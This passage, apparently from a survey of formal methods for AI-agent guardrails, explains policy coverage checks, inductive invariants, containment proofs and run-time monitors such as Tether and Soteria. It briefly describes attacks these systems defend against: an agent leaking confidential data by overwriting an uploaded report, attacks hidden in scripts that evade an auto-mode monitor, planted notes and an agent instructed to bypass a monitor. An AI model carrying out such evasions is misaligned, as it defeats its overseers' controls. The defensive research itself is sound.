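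No whole number satisfies this condition, so the deletion changes nothing. A test that needs less computation checks whether a single remaining rule covers the deleted one. Here [0, 50] leaves out record 100 and [51, 100] leaves out record 0, so the test rejects a harmless change. The test is sound because no record can become accessible if one remaining rule covers the deleted one. It is incomplete because it does not check what several rules cover together.

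With intervals, the exact answer is easy to compute. Text patterns are harder. Claude Code's rules for file paths have three wildcards: `?` stands for one character other than a slash, `*` for any text without a slash, and `**` for any text at all. Suppose an update deletes the prohibition on `secrets/**` and leaves these two:

> `secrets/*`
>
> `secrets/*/**`

The pattern `secrets/*` covers files directly in the folder, and `secrets/*/**` covers everything in its subfolders. Together they cover the deleted rule, but neither does so alone.

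In a longer pattern, each wildcard adds a yes/no condition, such as whether that part of the path contains a slash, which doubles the number of combinations. Fei and colleagues used this to turn logical formulas into sets of patterns, and proved that deciding coverage exactly is coNP-hard when patterns mix two or more kinds of wildcard. A method that solved every such case quickly could also quickly decide whether any formula built from "and", "or" and "not" is always true. Nobody has found such a method, and most computer scientists doubt one exists.

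A quick test is exact for shell command rules, because their only wildcard is a star that matches any text. To find out whether the remaining rules cover a deleted deny rule such as `git push *`, a checker can replace the star with a character that appears in no rule, such as "#", and see whether any remaining rule matches `git push #`. The rule `git *` does. Only a wildcard can match "#", and that wildcard would match any other text in the same place, so the rule covers the whole deleted pattern. If no rule matches, `git push #` is a command that would no longer be forbidden.

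For path rules, the checker tries to split the deleted pattern into consecutive pieces so that each element of a remaining pattern covers one piece. The time this takes grows only with the product of the two patterns' lengths. The checker can miss a remaining rule that covers the deleted one by itself. For example, `?*` and `*?` both match any non-empty name, but no split of either pattern shows that the other covers it.

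Fei and colleagues checked their two results about wildcards against an exact method based on automata, the kind of pattern-matching machine Zelkova's queries rely on. They tested every small case, which came to 617,612 questions about coverage, and 1,082 formulas for each pair of wildcard kinds. All the answers agreed with the proofs. This makes an error in the proofs less likely, but only the proofs apply to patterns of every length.

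In the simulated runs, a filter that used the fast test kept every restriction when it checked each set of rules that a session might load. When it pooled all the rules in force, it lost restrictions in 238 of the 20,000 runs. Pooling can lose a restriction because the rule that covers a permanent rule may last for only one session.

### Tightening one condition at a time

*Auto-Policy, not Auto-Skill* (Zhan, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses a similar shortcut for agents that control locks, sirens and cameras. Each policy consists of guards, which must all hold, and deny conditions, none of which may hold. The policy for unlocking a front door has six guards and one deny condition. Among other things, it requires evidence less than 30 seconds old that the resident is present, and it prohibits unlocking the door when the house is in vacation or lockdown mode.

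When a program proposes a new version of the policy, each old guard must be implied by some new guard on the same field, and each old deny condition must imply some new deny condition. The check accepts a cut in the limit from 30 seconds to 15, but if the program tries to raise it to 120, the check fails and the owner has to decide. The check takes less than 20 microseconds and needs no solver.

Like the single-rule test, this check doesn't account for the combined effect of several conditions. For example, splitting the deny condition "mode is vacation or lockdown" into two, one for each mode, doesn't change the policy's meaning. The check would still reject the edit, because neither new condition covers the old one on its own.

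In Zhan and colleagues' tests on the front-door policy, the check rejected all 140 loosenings and passed all 16 tightenings. Of the loosenings, 125 deleted conditions and 15 relaxed them, such as by accepting more kinds of sensor. All the tightenings took forms the check was built to recognise, such as an extra guard or a shorter time limit, so they don't show how often the check would reject a harmless rewrite. Zhan and colleagues also asked six configurations of open-weight language models to make two loosening changes each. The models made all 12 changes, and the check rejected them all.

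They used enumeration to test the program that evaluates the policy. For each of the seven conditions, they chose one to three acceptable values and two to six unacceptable ones, including missing fields, wrong types, a reading exactly 30 seconds old and a reading dated in the future. Combining these values in every possible way gives 378,000 states, which cover all 127 possible combinations of failed conditions. The program admitted exactly the 54 states in which every condition held, and it correctly identified the failed conditions in all the others.

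The grid test runs the actual program, so it can expose coding mistakes that a proof about the policy's formula would miss, such as treating the text "41" and the number 41 as equal. Zhan and colleagues wrote eight deliberately faulty evaluators, and each failed at least one of their checks. But the grid contains only the values they chose. If a bug made the evaluator accept readings exactly 4,000 seconds old, the test would catch it only if the grid included that age. A proof about the evaluator would cover every age. A solver can also compare two policies over all ages, but its result applies to the formulas, not the running code.

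### When the old policy was already too wide

A change can narrow a bad policy and still leave it bad. Suppose the owner of the original refund policy notices that R3 has no limit and caps unapproved refunds to gold customers at 5,000. The comparison correctly reports a narrowing, but the agent can still pay out 5,000 without approval. The same rule would be an expansion if compared with the repaired policy.

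Progent starts with a policy that a language model wrote from the user's request. If that policy is too generous, the extra permissions stay until a later update removes them. Zhan and colleagues tested a version of the front-door policy without the two guards on the resident's presence, and it admitted all 24 requests whose evidence of presence was out of date or did not come from an accepted source. An update that left this version's conditions unchanged would pass the tightening check.

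Wu, Jenkins and colleagues, in *Automatically Tightening Access Control Policies with Restricter*, look for excess permissions in the old policy itself. Their tool compares a Cedar policy with a log of past requests and adds conditions that exclude some of the access nobody has used. In a system for reviewing conference papers, the log might show that reviewers open only papers in their own area, and the tool would then make this a condition. Because the tool only adds conditions to permissions, the new policy never allows a request that the old one denied. To test the tool, the researchers loosened eight permissions, and it found suitable general conditions for six.

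However, the requests in a log may differ from those that people should be allowed to make. Wu and colleagues require the new policy to allow every logged request that the old one allowed, so the new policy keeps any permission that someone has already misused. A permission that staff need only in an emergency may not appear in the log, so the tool may remove it.

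## Covering every sequence of actions

Each query so far concerns a single action, so a policy can pass all of them and still allow harm that builds up over many calls. The repaired refund policy lets an agent pay out 100 without approval on an order of 100, but it doesn't stop the agent from refunding the same order fifty times, for a total of 5,000.

Some calls are harmful only because of what came before them. *Tether* (Sistla, Solko-Breslin and colleagues, 2026) describes a coding agent that may read a company's confidential inventory and may upload a status report to an outside site. The agent uploads the report, copies the inventory over it, and uploads the report again. The first and third commands are identical, but the third leaks the inventory. A policy that checks each command separately must allow both or block both.

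The policy therefore needs a record of the past. An application can pass a running count to Cedar as an extra fact, and LEANGUARD reads a history of earlier events. A proof about such a policy has to cover every sequence of actions the agent could produce, and these can be any length.

### Induction and the missing fact

Suppose an owner allows each customer at most five refunds of at most 100 each. The system stores a count of refunds and their total, which both start at zero, and applies this rule:

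> allow if amount ≤ 100 and count < 5

An allowed refund adds 1 to the count and its amount to the total, and a denied refund changes neither. The owner wants to prove that the total never exceeds 500.

Induction covers sequences of every length with two checks. The first is that the property holds at the start, which is obvious here because the total is 0. The second is that every allowed step preserves it. If both succeed, the property holds after one step, therefore after two, and so on without limit. The solver runs the second check by looking for a step that breaks the property:

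> total ≤ 500 and count < 5 and amount ≤ 100 and total + amount > 500

This query is satisfiable. The solver might return a total of 500, a count of 0 and an amount of 100, which brings the total to 600. But the agent can't have paid out 500 without making a refund, so no real sequence reaches that state. The proof fails even though the property is true.

It failed because "total ≤ 500" says nothing about how the total relates to the count. The owner can add that fact by proving a stronger statement:

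> total ≤ 100 × count and count ≤ 5

- **Start:** 0 ≤ 100 × 0, and 0 ≤ 5.
- **Step:** if total ≤ 100 × count and amount ≤ 100, then total + amount ≤ 100 × (count + 1). The rule requires count < 5, so the new count is at most 5.
- **Conclusion:** the total is at most 100 × 5, which is 500.

A statement that passes the start and step checks is called an inductive invariant. This one holds after any number of refund attempts, and it implies the property the owner wanted.

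The queries in this example are easy for the solver, which answered them all correctly, but the checker also needed a statement that nobody had given it. Without such a statement, the checker should return "inconclusive". It should report a violation only when it has a sequence of allowed actions that leads from the start to the bad state.

People often have to supply the extra statement. Tools can guess many of the common ones, but no tool can always succeed. This is true even for Cedar, which has no loops, because an agent that calls the policy repeatedly creates a loop when stored values carry over between calls. In the 1960s Marvin Minsky showed that two unlimited counters, with steps that add 1, subtract 1 or test for zero, can simulate any computer program. A policy could allow only the actions that carry out such a program's next instruction. Deciding whether a bad state is reachable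 would then again mean solving the halting problem.

### The model as an oracle

In *Containment Verification*, Moon and Varshney (2026) use induction to verify an agent framework, the host software that passes a model's actions to its tools. Their proof makes no assumption about the model, treating it as an oracle that may emit any action of the right type at any step.

Moon and Varshney write the proof in Dafny, a programming language with a built-in verifier. They represent the model as a method that returns a value of type Action and has no body. The verifier can't tell which value the method will return, so it must prove that the policy holds for every possible value. This is called "havoc" in verification languages. The result covers a well-behaved model, one that follows a planted instruction, and one far more capable than today's. They contrast this with safety training and with monitoring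 a model's reasoning, which depend on learned behaviour that nobody can formally verify.

#### What the theorem needs

The theorem describes the framework as a labelled transition system, which has five parts:

- a set of states S
- a set of typed actions A, from which the model chooses
- a set of boundary events E, which stand for effects on the outside world
- a starting state s⁰
- a relation that lists which event e and next state s′ can follow when the model emits action a in state s

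The system must be total, meaning that every combination of state and action has at least one event and next state. A rejected action produces a "no effect" event. If the system were not total, a designer could leave a dangerous action out of the relation. No modelled run would then contain that action, and the theorem would hold without covering what the program does when the model emits it.

The policy is a condition Π(s, a, e, s′) on each step. For the refund rule, Π might require that if e is a payment, its amount is at most 100 and the count in s is below 5.

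Proving this directly about a full implementation is awkward, so the theorem uses two systems that share the same actions. M is a simple abstract model and I is a detailed model of the implementation. For refunds, M could store just the count and the total, while I stores a list of payment records. A relation R says which states correspond: here, the list's length must equal the count and its sum must equal the total. A second relation, Q, matches events, such as a request to the payment service for 80 and the abstract event "refund 80". I refines M if three conditions hold:

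- **R1, start:** the two starting states correspond. An empty list matches a count and total of zero.
- **R2, step:** whenever two states correspond and I takes a step on action a, M can take a step on the same action, with a matching event and a corresponding next state.
- **R3, safety:** if M's step satisfies M's policy, the matching step of I satisfies I's policy.

The theorem states that if every step of M satisfies M's policy under every possible sequence of actions, then every step of I satisfies I's policy, regardless of what chooses the actions.

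The proof follows a run of I one step at a time. R1 gives a starting point in M, and R2 matches each step of I with a step of M on the same action. This builds a complete run of M with exactly the actions the model chose. The theorem assumes that M is safe on all action sequences, so it is safe on this one, and R3 implies that I is safe on it too.

M may allow behaviour that the implementation never shows, which makes M an over-approximation. If M is too loose, it will allow unsafe runs and the proof will fail, even though the implementation is safe.

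Havoc allows the model to emit any action, including useless ones forever. A proof under this assumption can therefore rule out effects that break the policy, but it cannot show that a customer eventually gets a refund.

#### PocketFlow

Moon and Varshney applied the theorem to PocketFlow, whose author describes it as a 100-line framework. A PocketFlow program is a graph of nodes, and after each node runs, a dispatch loop follows the edge whose label matches the node's action. The verified interface has only four variants of action. The policy governs three kinds of event:

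- The agent may read a file only if its path starts with the workspace folder.
- It may call a tool only if the tool's name is on a list.
- It may take another step only while it is below a step limit.

The proof relies mainly on two lemmas. One establishes R1, and the other shows that every step of the implementation corresponds to a step of the abstract model. As in the refund example, the policy alone wasn't enough for induction, so the invariant also requires, among other things, that the length of the recorded history match the step count. A final lemma combines these results to show that in every run, every recorded path, tool call and step count stays within its limit.

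The language models Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Opus 4.7 wrote the specifications and proofs. Dafny checks every proof and rejects any faulty ones. The pipeline separately tests for specifications that are empty or too weak. Moon and Varshney ran the pipeline four times on two programs, a file reader and an agent that answers questions from retrieved documents. Dafny verified each path through the graph in 1.2 to 2.5 seconds, and each run used between 1.6 and 3.4 million tokens. They then compiled the verified code to Python and gave it a mixture of permitted and forbidden actions, and it recorded only permitted events.

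As far as Moon and Varshney know, this is the first deductive proof about an agent framework, but the policy it establishes is modest. The tool rule checks tool names but not arguments, so an agent with a refund tool on its list could pay out any amount. If the list includes a general shell, the agent can do whatever the shell can do. Moon and Varshney acknowledge that wider interfaces need more proof cases and that nobody has yet tried the method on a framework with dozens of action types. The guarantee also assumes that every effect passes through the interface.

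### Three other ways to cover a sequence

Other systems from 2026 differ in what their proofs cover. Sistla and colleagues track how data moves between files. *SOTERIA* (He, Desai and colleagues, 2026) verifies an agent's plan before the agent acts. *Methods for Formal Verification of Agent Skills* (Metere, 2026) searches all sessions up to a fixed length.

| Work | The proof ranges over | What it establishes |
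|---|---|---|
| Moon and Varshney | any typed action at every step, for runs of any length | every modelled effect obeys the policy |
| Sistla and colleagues | every starting state and every finite run of allowed actions | one policy has seven security invariants |
| He and colleagues | every path through one plan, with any tool results that fit the tools' contracts | calls are valid, the plan can't get stuck, and the domain's rules hold |
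| Metere | every session up to a maximum number of tool calls | every change to the outside world has an approved entry in the audit log |

#### Tether

In Tether, the system that Sistla and colleagues built, each file and network address has a label such as "public" or "sensitive". A copy takes on the label of the original, even if the data passes through a long chain of temporary files. When the agent copies the inventory over the status report, the report becomes sensitive, and a rule that allows only public files to be uploaded blocks the second upload. If the agent reads a sensitive file, Tether also labels the agent's context as sensitive and applies that label to whatever the agent then writes.

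The labels supply the kind of extra fact that the refund proof needed. Suppose we want to prove that no sensitive data reaches an outside site. A step check on this property alone fails in a state where the report contains the inventory but is still labelled "public". The proof also needs the statement that every file containing sensitive data is labelled sensitive. This is true at the start if the owner labels the files correctly, and it stays true after each copy.

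A shell command can do almost anything, so Tether first runs it on a disposable layer over the file system. It records the command's system calls, holds back its network requests, and translates what it observes into 11 kinds of abstract action, such as "copy" and "upload". A policy engine written in Lean then checks these actions against the policy, and Tether commits or discards the changes based on the result. The translation over-approximates what the command did. For example, if a script reads one file and then writes another, Tether assumes that data moved between them.

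Sistla and colleagues wrote a policy of 24 rules and proved by induction that it has seven invariants. One is that secret data never leaves the local machine or network. Another is that once the agent has seen sensitive or untrusted data, it can't raise its own privileges. A language model drafted the proofs, and Lean checked them. The results hold for every starting state and for runs of any length, but they apply to the abstract actions, not the commands themselves.

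To measure how the policy performs, the researchers replayed recorded agent runs from two benchmarks of software and system administration tasks. They also tested Claude Code's auto mode, in which a language model (here Claude Sonnet 5) decides whether each command may run.

| Monitor | Attacks blocked (of 344) | Harmless runs blocked (of 1,590) |
|---|---|---|
| Tether | 344 | 74 (4.7%) |
| Auto mode, default rules | 315 | 155 (9.7%) |
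| Auto mode, given Tether's policy as text | 307 | 55 (3.5%) |

Auto mode missed attacks hidden inside scripts, where the command line doesn't show what the script will do. Of Tether's 74 false alarms, 50 came from unrequested edits to protected files, and 17 came from commands such as a recursive search, which opens every file in its path, including secret ones.

The perfect score covers only runs whose every action Tether can trace and model, which leaves out background processes and databases. Sistla and colleagues found that 28.2% of runs on one benchmark and 22.1% on the other would require a judgement about content, such as whether new code in a permitted file is malicious, which no rule about data flow can settle. They also refined the policy using runs from the same benchmarks, so it may block harmless work more often elsewhere.

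In a separate test with ten tasks, an agent told to get around the monitor succeeded 40% of the time against an early version and never against the third version. The bugs the test exposed were in the code that translates system calls, which the Lean proofs don't cover.

#### Soteria

A monitor like Tether can block a prohibited action but can't make an agent take a required one. One benchmark that He and colleagues used requires the agent to read a file back after writing it, to confirm the result. The agent violates this rule only if it finishes without reading the file, so no violation has occurred at the time of the write.

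Soteria addresses this by having a language model write a complete plan first. The plan is a graph whose edges are tool calls, and each edge can have a guard, a condition that must hold before the plan follows it. Before any tool runs, Dafny checks three things about the plan:

- **Tool contracts.** Each tool has a precondition on its inputs and a postcondition on its results. Every call must satisfy the precondition.
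- **Progress.** Every step must be reachable, and at every step at least one guard must hold. A plan with branches for "under 24 hours" and "over 24 hours" would fail, because a booking made exactly 24 hours ago has nowhere to go.
- **Policy compliance.** Every path to an end state must obey the domain's rules, including rules about order and about where a value came from.

In the paper's example, a customer wants to cancel a flight. The plan looks up the reservation, calculates how long ago the customer booked, and cancels if it was within 24 hours. The airline also requires a check that the customer hasn't already flown any part of the trip. The verifier treats the tools' results as unknowns, limited only by the postconditions. It keeps a formula for what is known at each step and a log of the calls made on each path. On the path that cancels the booking, the log has no check for flown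 flights, so the verifier rejects the plan and sends the planner the reason. The planner can retry up to eight times.

Plans passed verification much more often when planners could build them from sub-plans that had already passed. With GPT-5.4-mini on the airline tasks, 65 of 68 plans passed within the retry limit, compared with 38 of 60 when the planner wrote each plan from scratch.

A verified plan guarantees nothing if the agent departs from it, which Soteria allows, so a run-time monitor checks each call against the same rules. He et al. tested the components on the 50 airline tasks, adding them one at a time. "Clean" below means the agent broke no rule, and "success" means it also completed the task.

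| Configuration | GPT-5.4-mini: clean | GPT-5.4-mini: success | Gemini 3 Flash: clean | Gemini 3 Flash: success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unverified plan | 74% | 44% | 54% | 32% |
| With verification | 80% | 46% | 56% | 32% |
| With sub-plans | 80% | 50% | 58% | 38% |
| With run-time monitor | 100% | 60% | 100% | 62% |

Verification alone had little effect on how often agents broke the rules. The monitor produced the 100% result, which held for all four models on all 207 tasks in three benchmarks. Like LEANGUARD's zeros, that result follows from the design.

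With Soteria, agents also completed more tasks without violations than under any of the four alternatives, by between 4.7 and 43.9 percentage points. When the monitor blocks a call, the plan shows the agent what it can do instead. On Toolathlon, the hardest benchmark, Claude Opus 4.6 finished fewer tasks overall with Soteria (18.6%) than with no guardrail (30.2%), although with no guardrail it finished only 11.6% of tasks without a violation. Planning also adds to the cost. On the airline tasks, Soteria raised the same model's cost per task from $0.32 to $0.80.

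#### Bounded checking of skills

Bounded model checking needs no invariant because it examines only sequences up to a maximum length. Metere applies it to agent skills, which are packages of written instructions and scripts that an agent can load. Each skill declares the capabilities it needs, such as reading files or contacting a website.

The method has three parts. A static analysis checks the scripts for effects that the skill hasn't declared, and a typed interface rejects tool calls outside the declared capabilities. Neither depends on the length of a session. The third part searches sessions of up to K tool calls for one in which something in the outside world changes without a matching approved entry in the audit log. If the search finds none, no session within that limit has this fault.

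The theorem does not cover call K + 1. Suppose someone writes the refund rule with "count ≤ 5" instead of "count < 5". The agent can then make a sixth refund and bring the total to 600. Searching all sequences of up to five refunds would miss the mistake, but extending the search to six would find it.

A bounded search can sometimes cover every possible session. Under the correct rule, the system denies every refund after the fifth, and denied refunds change nothing, so searching up to five allowed refunds is enough. Metere chooses a bound for a different reason, because the run-time system already compares the log with the actual changes each time it empties a buffer of pending actions, typically after about 100 tool calls. Sessions longer than the bound therefore rely on this run-time check rather than on a proof.

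The published code searches by enumerating sequences one by one, which doesn't reach that length. A skill with D declared capabilities has (D + 1)ᴷ sequences. Metere considers enumeration feasible for up to ten capabilities and eight calls, which gives about 214 million sequences. The paper's worked example, a skill that fetches and summarises web pages, has three capabilities and a bound of 100, so enumeration would have to go through about 10⁶⁰ sequences. The example uses Z3 instead, which takes a few seconds, but the published code doesn't include a solver.

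The static analysis has a similar gap. Its soundness theorem assumes an analyser that never misses an effect, but the code searches scripts for known text patterns and can miss a disguised call. In the worked example, the analysis caught a real omission, a script that wrote to a cache folder without declaring it. The only other evidence is 53 passing unit tests, with no measurements on working agents.

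### Limiting the facts instead of the length

A different kind of limit, on how many facts can be true at any one time, makes verification decidable for sequences of any length. *Bounded Situation Calculus Action Theories* (De Giacomo, Lespérance and Patrizi, 2015) shows this for systems described in the situation calculus, a logic for representing how actions change which facts are true. The number of objects that can ever appear is still infinite.

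One example is a warehouse with k storage places and a shipping dock, each holding at most one item. Items can keep arriving and leaving forever, and each arrival may be a new item. But at any moment, at most k + 1 facts of the form "item x is at place y" are true.

Verification becomes decidable because only the pattern of items matters, not their identities. An otherwise empty warehouse with item 17 on the dock behaves exactly like one with item 4,000,000 there, so a checker can treat the two as a single state. A bounded number of facts allows only finitely many patterns, so the infinite system reduces to a finite one that satisfies the same formulas. The checker can then explore all of the finite system without anyone supplying an invariant. This works for properties about what must never happen and what must eventually happen.

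A designer can create such a limit by blocking any action that would exceed it. De Giacomo and colleagues give the example of a phone that can't take another photo when its storage is full. A support agent's policy could likewise block a twenty-first ticket while twenty are open. The designer has to make sure some action can always free up space, or the agent will get stuck.

The problem is EXPTIME-complete, so the time needed can grow exponentially with the size of the description, and no algorithm can avoid that in every case. The method also can't handle unlimited arithmetic, because "less than" is true of infinitely many pairs of whole numbers. It works well for a rule about which tickets are open, but a running total of refunds is usually easier to handle with an invariant.

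## How the checked action is derived from the real call

A language model emits text, but the proofs so far concern typed actions. A program has to convert the text into an action, and a mistake in that program can mean that the proof doesn't apply to the real call. Moon and Varshney prove containment for any sequence of typed actions, but they assume that the parser that reads the model's output and the code that passes the result to the verified program are correct. If the modelled refund differs from the one that the payment service receives, the proof does not cover the actual payment.

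### One refund, from text to payment

Suppose a customer wants 80 back on a kettle that cost 120. The model calls the refund tool with the amount "80" and the order "latest", and leaves out the currency. The call then goes through seven steps, each of which can go wrong.

| Step | The kettle refund | A possible mistake |
|---|---|---|
| Parse the text | The adapter reads the tool's name, the order and the amount. | It reads "1.250" as one and a quarter, but the tool reads it as 1,250. |
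| Fill in defaults | It adds the currency that the tool uses when a call names none. | It assumes dollars, but the tool uses the currency of the customer's account. |
| Resolve names | It replaces "latest" with order 1042. | The customer places another order, and the tool looks up "latest" again. |
| Look up facts | It finds a price of 120, no approval and a gold customer. | It accepts the model's word that a manager has approved. |
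| Build the action | amount = 80, price = 120, approved = no, gold = yes | The action has no field for something that affects the payment. |
| Get a verdict | R1 allows the refund. | The host treats a missing verdict as "allow". |
| Execute | The host sends the refund to the payment service. | It sends the model's original text, which the service interprets afresh. |

The lookup is especially important when an attacker is trying to mislead the agent. In LEANGUARD, the adapter treats the whole call as untrusted and derives the facts from a snapshot of the company's records. Sankar and colleagues point out that a planted note claiming the customer has already agreed therefore does not affect the verdict.

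### When a proof about actions covers real effects

The adapter computes a function α that maps each raw call c to a modelled action α(c). Let γ(a) be the set of real effects that a modelled action a stands for. For a refund with amount = 80, γ(a) might contain only a payment of 80 dollars, or a payment of 80 in each currency the tool supports.

Every allowed call is safe if two conditions hold:

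1. **Coverage:** for every raw call c, the real effect of c is in γ(α(c)).
2. **Safe permissions:** whenever the policy allows an action a, every effect in γ(a) is safe.

Suppose the policy allows α(c). Every effect in γ(α(c)) is then safe by the second condition. The real effect of c is one of these effects by the first condition, so it is safe too.

The set γ(a) may include effects that the call could never have, which makes it an over-approximation. The argument still works, but the policy must deny an action if any of the extra effects would be unsafe.

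A solver establishes only part of the second condition. For the repaired refund policy, it proves that every allowed action has an approval or an amount of at most 100. Someone still has to show that such an action represents only acceptable payments, which the solver can't do because its formula contains numbers, not payments.

The argument also relies on three premises about how the system runs:

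- **Complete mediation.** The argument covers only effects that come from a checked call. If the agent's program also holds a password for the payment service, it can pay people without producing a call for the adapter to translate.
- **Current facts.** The action that the adapter builds and the effect of the tool both depend on the state of the world. If the adapter reads one state and the tool acts in a later one, coverage has to hold for the later effect and the earlier action.
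- **Same object.** If the host checks one call and executes another, the argument covers a call that never ran.

Moon and Varshney name three ways a system built on their theorem could still fail. Dafny detects only one, a faulty proof that the implementation matches the abstract model. It can't detect an effect that bypasses the modelled interface or a formal policy that omits something the owner cares about.

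### A missing currency

Suppose the owner wants to require approval for any refund worth more than $100. The shop sold only in dollars when a developer wrote the action model, so the model has an amount but no currency. But the tool pays in the currency of the customer's account. When a British customer asks for a full refund on a £100 order, the adapter builds an action with amount = 100. R1 allows it, and the tool pays £100. At $1.30 to the pound, that is an unapproved refund of $130.

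The solver correctly determined that the number in the amount field is at most 100. If "amount = 100" means 100 dollars, the real payment lies outside γ(a) and coverage fails. If it means 100 in any currency, coverage holds, but the policy allows an action that includes unsafe payments. No definition of γ can satisfy both conditions, because the policy allowed a call whose real effect was unsafe.

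One repair is to add a currency field and require "currency = USD" wherever a rule permits a refund without approval. Refunds in pounds then need approval. To permit small pound refunds without approval, the adapter can convert the amount to dollars, round up and pass on the result. The adapter then also has to look up the exchange rate, which can go out of date. The amount and the price must also be in the same currency when they are compared.

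The other repair keeps the old fields and allows for any currency the tool might use, so the policy's limit must hold even for the most valuable one. If the owner assumes that one unit is never worth more than $1.50, an unapproved refund can be at most 66 units, because 67 could be worth $100.50. The table shows the effect on unapproved refunds that really are in dollars, counting each whole amount from 1 to 100 once.

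| Currencies the tool may use | Assumed highest value of one unit | Limit without approval | Needless denials |
|---|---|---|---|
| dollars | $1 | 100 | 0 of 100 |
| dollars, euros, pounds | $1.50 | 66 | 34 of 100 |
| the same and Kuwaiti dinars | $4 | 25 | 75 of 100 |
| any currency, with no upper limit on its value | none | 0 | 100 of 100 |

Adding the field takes more work but avoids these denials.

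Moon and Varshney had language models write specifications from a fixed template. For an agent that answers questions from retrieved documents, the template had no field for one of the agent's important effects. In one configuration, the language model left the nearest field empty, so a safety rule about every entry in that field was true because there were no entries. Dafny accepted the proof, and the specification passed all three of the pipeline's tests for poor specifications. Moon and Varshney recommend also testing that each safety rule applies to something the agent can do.

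### Adapters that change the call

In *Understanding Tool-Mediated Interaction Failures in Agentic GUI Software*, Shao, Liu and colleagues (2026) looked for faults in the interaction between model and tool in 40 open-source applications where a language model operates a browser, desktop or phone through its graphical interface. From about 2,000 issue reports, they confirmed 99 defects by examining fixes or reproducing the failures. They then searched the other applications for the same mistakes, bringing the total to 335 failures.

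Ten of the applications (25%) had adapters that changed what an argument meant. One adapter replaced a request to scroll 200 pixels with a system setting of 500, so the page moved past its target. Another expanded a short search query into irrelevant text. Both calls were correctly formed, so a format check would have passed them. A policy that limited scrolling to 300 pixels but checked the original call would have allowed the scroll of 500.

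Thirteen applications (33%) acted without checking that the target was ready. One sent commands to a terminal window before opening it, and another typed a message before selecting the chat box. In a related failure, a desktop agent tried to click "Send", but its own transparent status window covered the button and received the click, so the message was never sent. The effect of "click at these coordinates" depends on which window is on top, so an action model needs to include that as well as the coordinates.

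Mismatches between the model's output and the format the tool expected were the most common problem in this part of the software, affecting 63% of the applications. One parser crashed because a pair of coordinates had no comma between them. A crash before execution can't let an unsafe call through, so refusing whatever the adapter can't parse is sound, though some tasks will fail that a more tolerant parser would have completed. With a more tolerant parser, however, the adapter and the tool may interpret a malformed call differently.

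Of the 335 failures, 119 produced wrong behaviour without stopping the program, so an error message might not reveal them. The percentages measure how many applications had at least one confirmed failure, not how many calls go wrong, and only about 17 of the failures involved changed arguments. The study therefore shows that these mistakes occur in real adapters, but not how often they would lead to a wrong policy decision.

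### One form for equivalent calls

An agent can make the same request in several ways. *Faramesh* (Fatmi, 2026) gives three examples: the sentence "Deploy the payments service to production", a call to a tool named "deploy" with the environment "prod", and a "release" action with the environment "production". A rule that mentions only one of these forms might miss the others.

Faramesh, which Fatmi's company develops, first turns each request into a canonical action, a standard form for all requests with the same effect. It extracts the relevant fields and discards the model's explanation. It then fills in defaults, replaces synonyms with fixed terms and sorts the fields. Finally it computes a hash, a short fingerprint that in practice changes whenever any part of the action does. Fatmi sets four requirements:

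- Each executable request has exactly one canonical form.
- Requests with the same effects have the same form.
- Converting the same request again gives the same form.
- Every decision and execution is tied to the hash of one form.

The greater danger to the transfer argument is that requests with *different* effects get the same form. Fatmi writes that any change in meaning produces a new form, but this isn't one of the four requirements and holds only if the form has all the necessary fields. Without a currency field, refunds of 100 dollars and 100 pounds would have the same hash. Even small clean-ups are safe only in some fields. In Fatmi's example, the conversion drops a space from the end of an email, which is harmless, but doing the same to a password would be wrong.

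The hash also helps ensure that the host executes what the policy checked. A tool accepts an action only with a signed permit that contains the action's hash, the policy version and a fingerprint of the system's state. If anything changes an argument after the check, the hashes no longer match and the tool refuses the action. The tool must also act on the canonical fields. If it parses the original text again instead, it can pay a different refund from the one the permit covers.

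By default, Faramesh also runs the action for each hash only once, which prevents a retry from paying a customer twice. In a test with a million duplicate requests, no action ran twice. But an agent may have good reason to issue two refunds of 20 on one order, for two broken cups. The canonical form would need a field, such as an item number, to distinguish the two refunds.

The rest of the evidence comes from a small benchmark on one computer. The median decision took 2.24 milliseconds, and none of the reported attempts to run an action without a valid permit succeeded. Fatmi also reports coverage of 0.9993 in normal operation, defined as one minus the share of execution attempts that ran without a valid permit. Read literally, this means about 7 attempts in 10,000 ran without one, which is hard to reconcile with the earlier result. Fatmi attributes the gap to deliberate faults and malformed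 requests in the test, so the figure may count attempts that the tool rejected. In another test, 10,000 requests with the same meaning all produced the same hash. This shows that the conversion is consistent, but not that its result matches what the tool does. Fatmi assumes that every path passes through the check, that the form is complete and that tools follow the verdict, and excludes tools' implicit side effects.

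In *PACE*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) describe a system that fixes each argument of a call as a value or as a reference to a particular version of a resource before it checks the call. If it can do neither, it refuses the call. The proofs cover a design that also checks the final call after any changes. The version they tested can restore a call it had meant to block, or repair a call and send it without a second check, and these calls can fall outside the proofs. That version had the lowest attack success rate in 62 of 79 comparisons and tied in another 14.

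### Facts that expire and outcomes nobody knows

Suppose a manager approves a refund of 150 and then withdraws the approval just after the adapter looks it up. The policy allows approved refunds, but this one is no longer approved by the time the tool pays it.

*From Intent to Execution Grant* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) proposes a set of rules for this interval, called EBL-Core. The system applies the policy to the final action with every value filled in, such as the exact recipient and amount, because an approval for an earlier draft may not cover it. An approval can lead only to a grant for that one action, and the system checks the conditions again when the host uses the grant. Missing, expired or conflicting evidence never counts as valid.

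In each of 100 trials, Wu and colleagues made 32 simultaneous attempts to use the same grant in an example program for financial transfers, and exactly one succeeded. The program kept its grants in memory and produced only test effects, so the trials don't show how a payment system would behave after a crash. Wu and colleagues assume complete mediation, true evidence and faithful execution, which whoever deploys the system must ensure.

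LEANGUARD attaches a revision number to each snapshot of the company's records. A customer's confirmation is valid for one proposed call at one revision, and the agent can use it only once.

A second check shortens the delay, but the facts can still change in the time that remains. To prevent this, the payment service has to make the condition part of its own transaction, for example "refund 80 only if order 1042 is still at revision 7". If a service doesn't offer this, the owner can keep the delay short or prevent other programs from changing the relevant facts during the call.

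Calls that run in parallel can invalidate the facts each was checked against. Trofimov and Novikov (2026), in *When Tool Calls Succeed but Workflows Fail*, give the example of an agent with a travel budget of 1,500 euros that books a flight for 900 and a hotel for 700 at the same time. Each price is within the budget, so both bookings succeed, and the agent has spent 1,600. It cancels the hotel, but the flight is non-refundable. The system could have prevented this by reserving 900 euros before booking the flight. It would then have checked the hotel price against the remaining 600 euros and denied the booking.

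The host can't always determine whether a call worked. If the payment service makes a refund but its reply gets lost, the host registers only a timeout. Sending the request again may pay the customer twice, while recording a failure would leave the refund out of the count for the five-refund limit. The sound choice is to count the refund as paid until the service confirms otherwise, although the customer may lose one of the five refunds if it never went through. A retry is safe if the service detects and ignores repeated requests.

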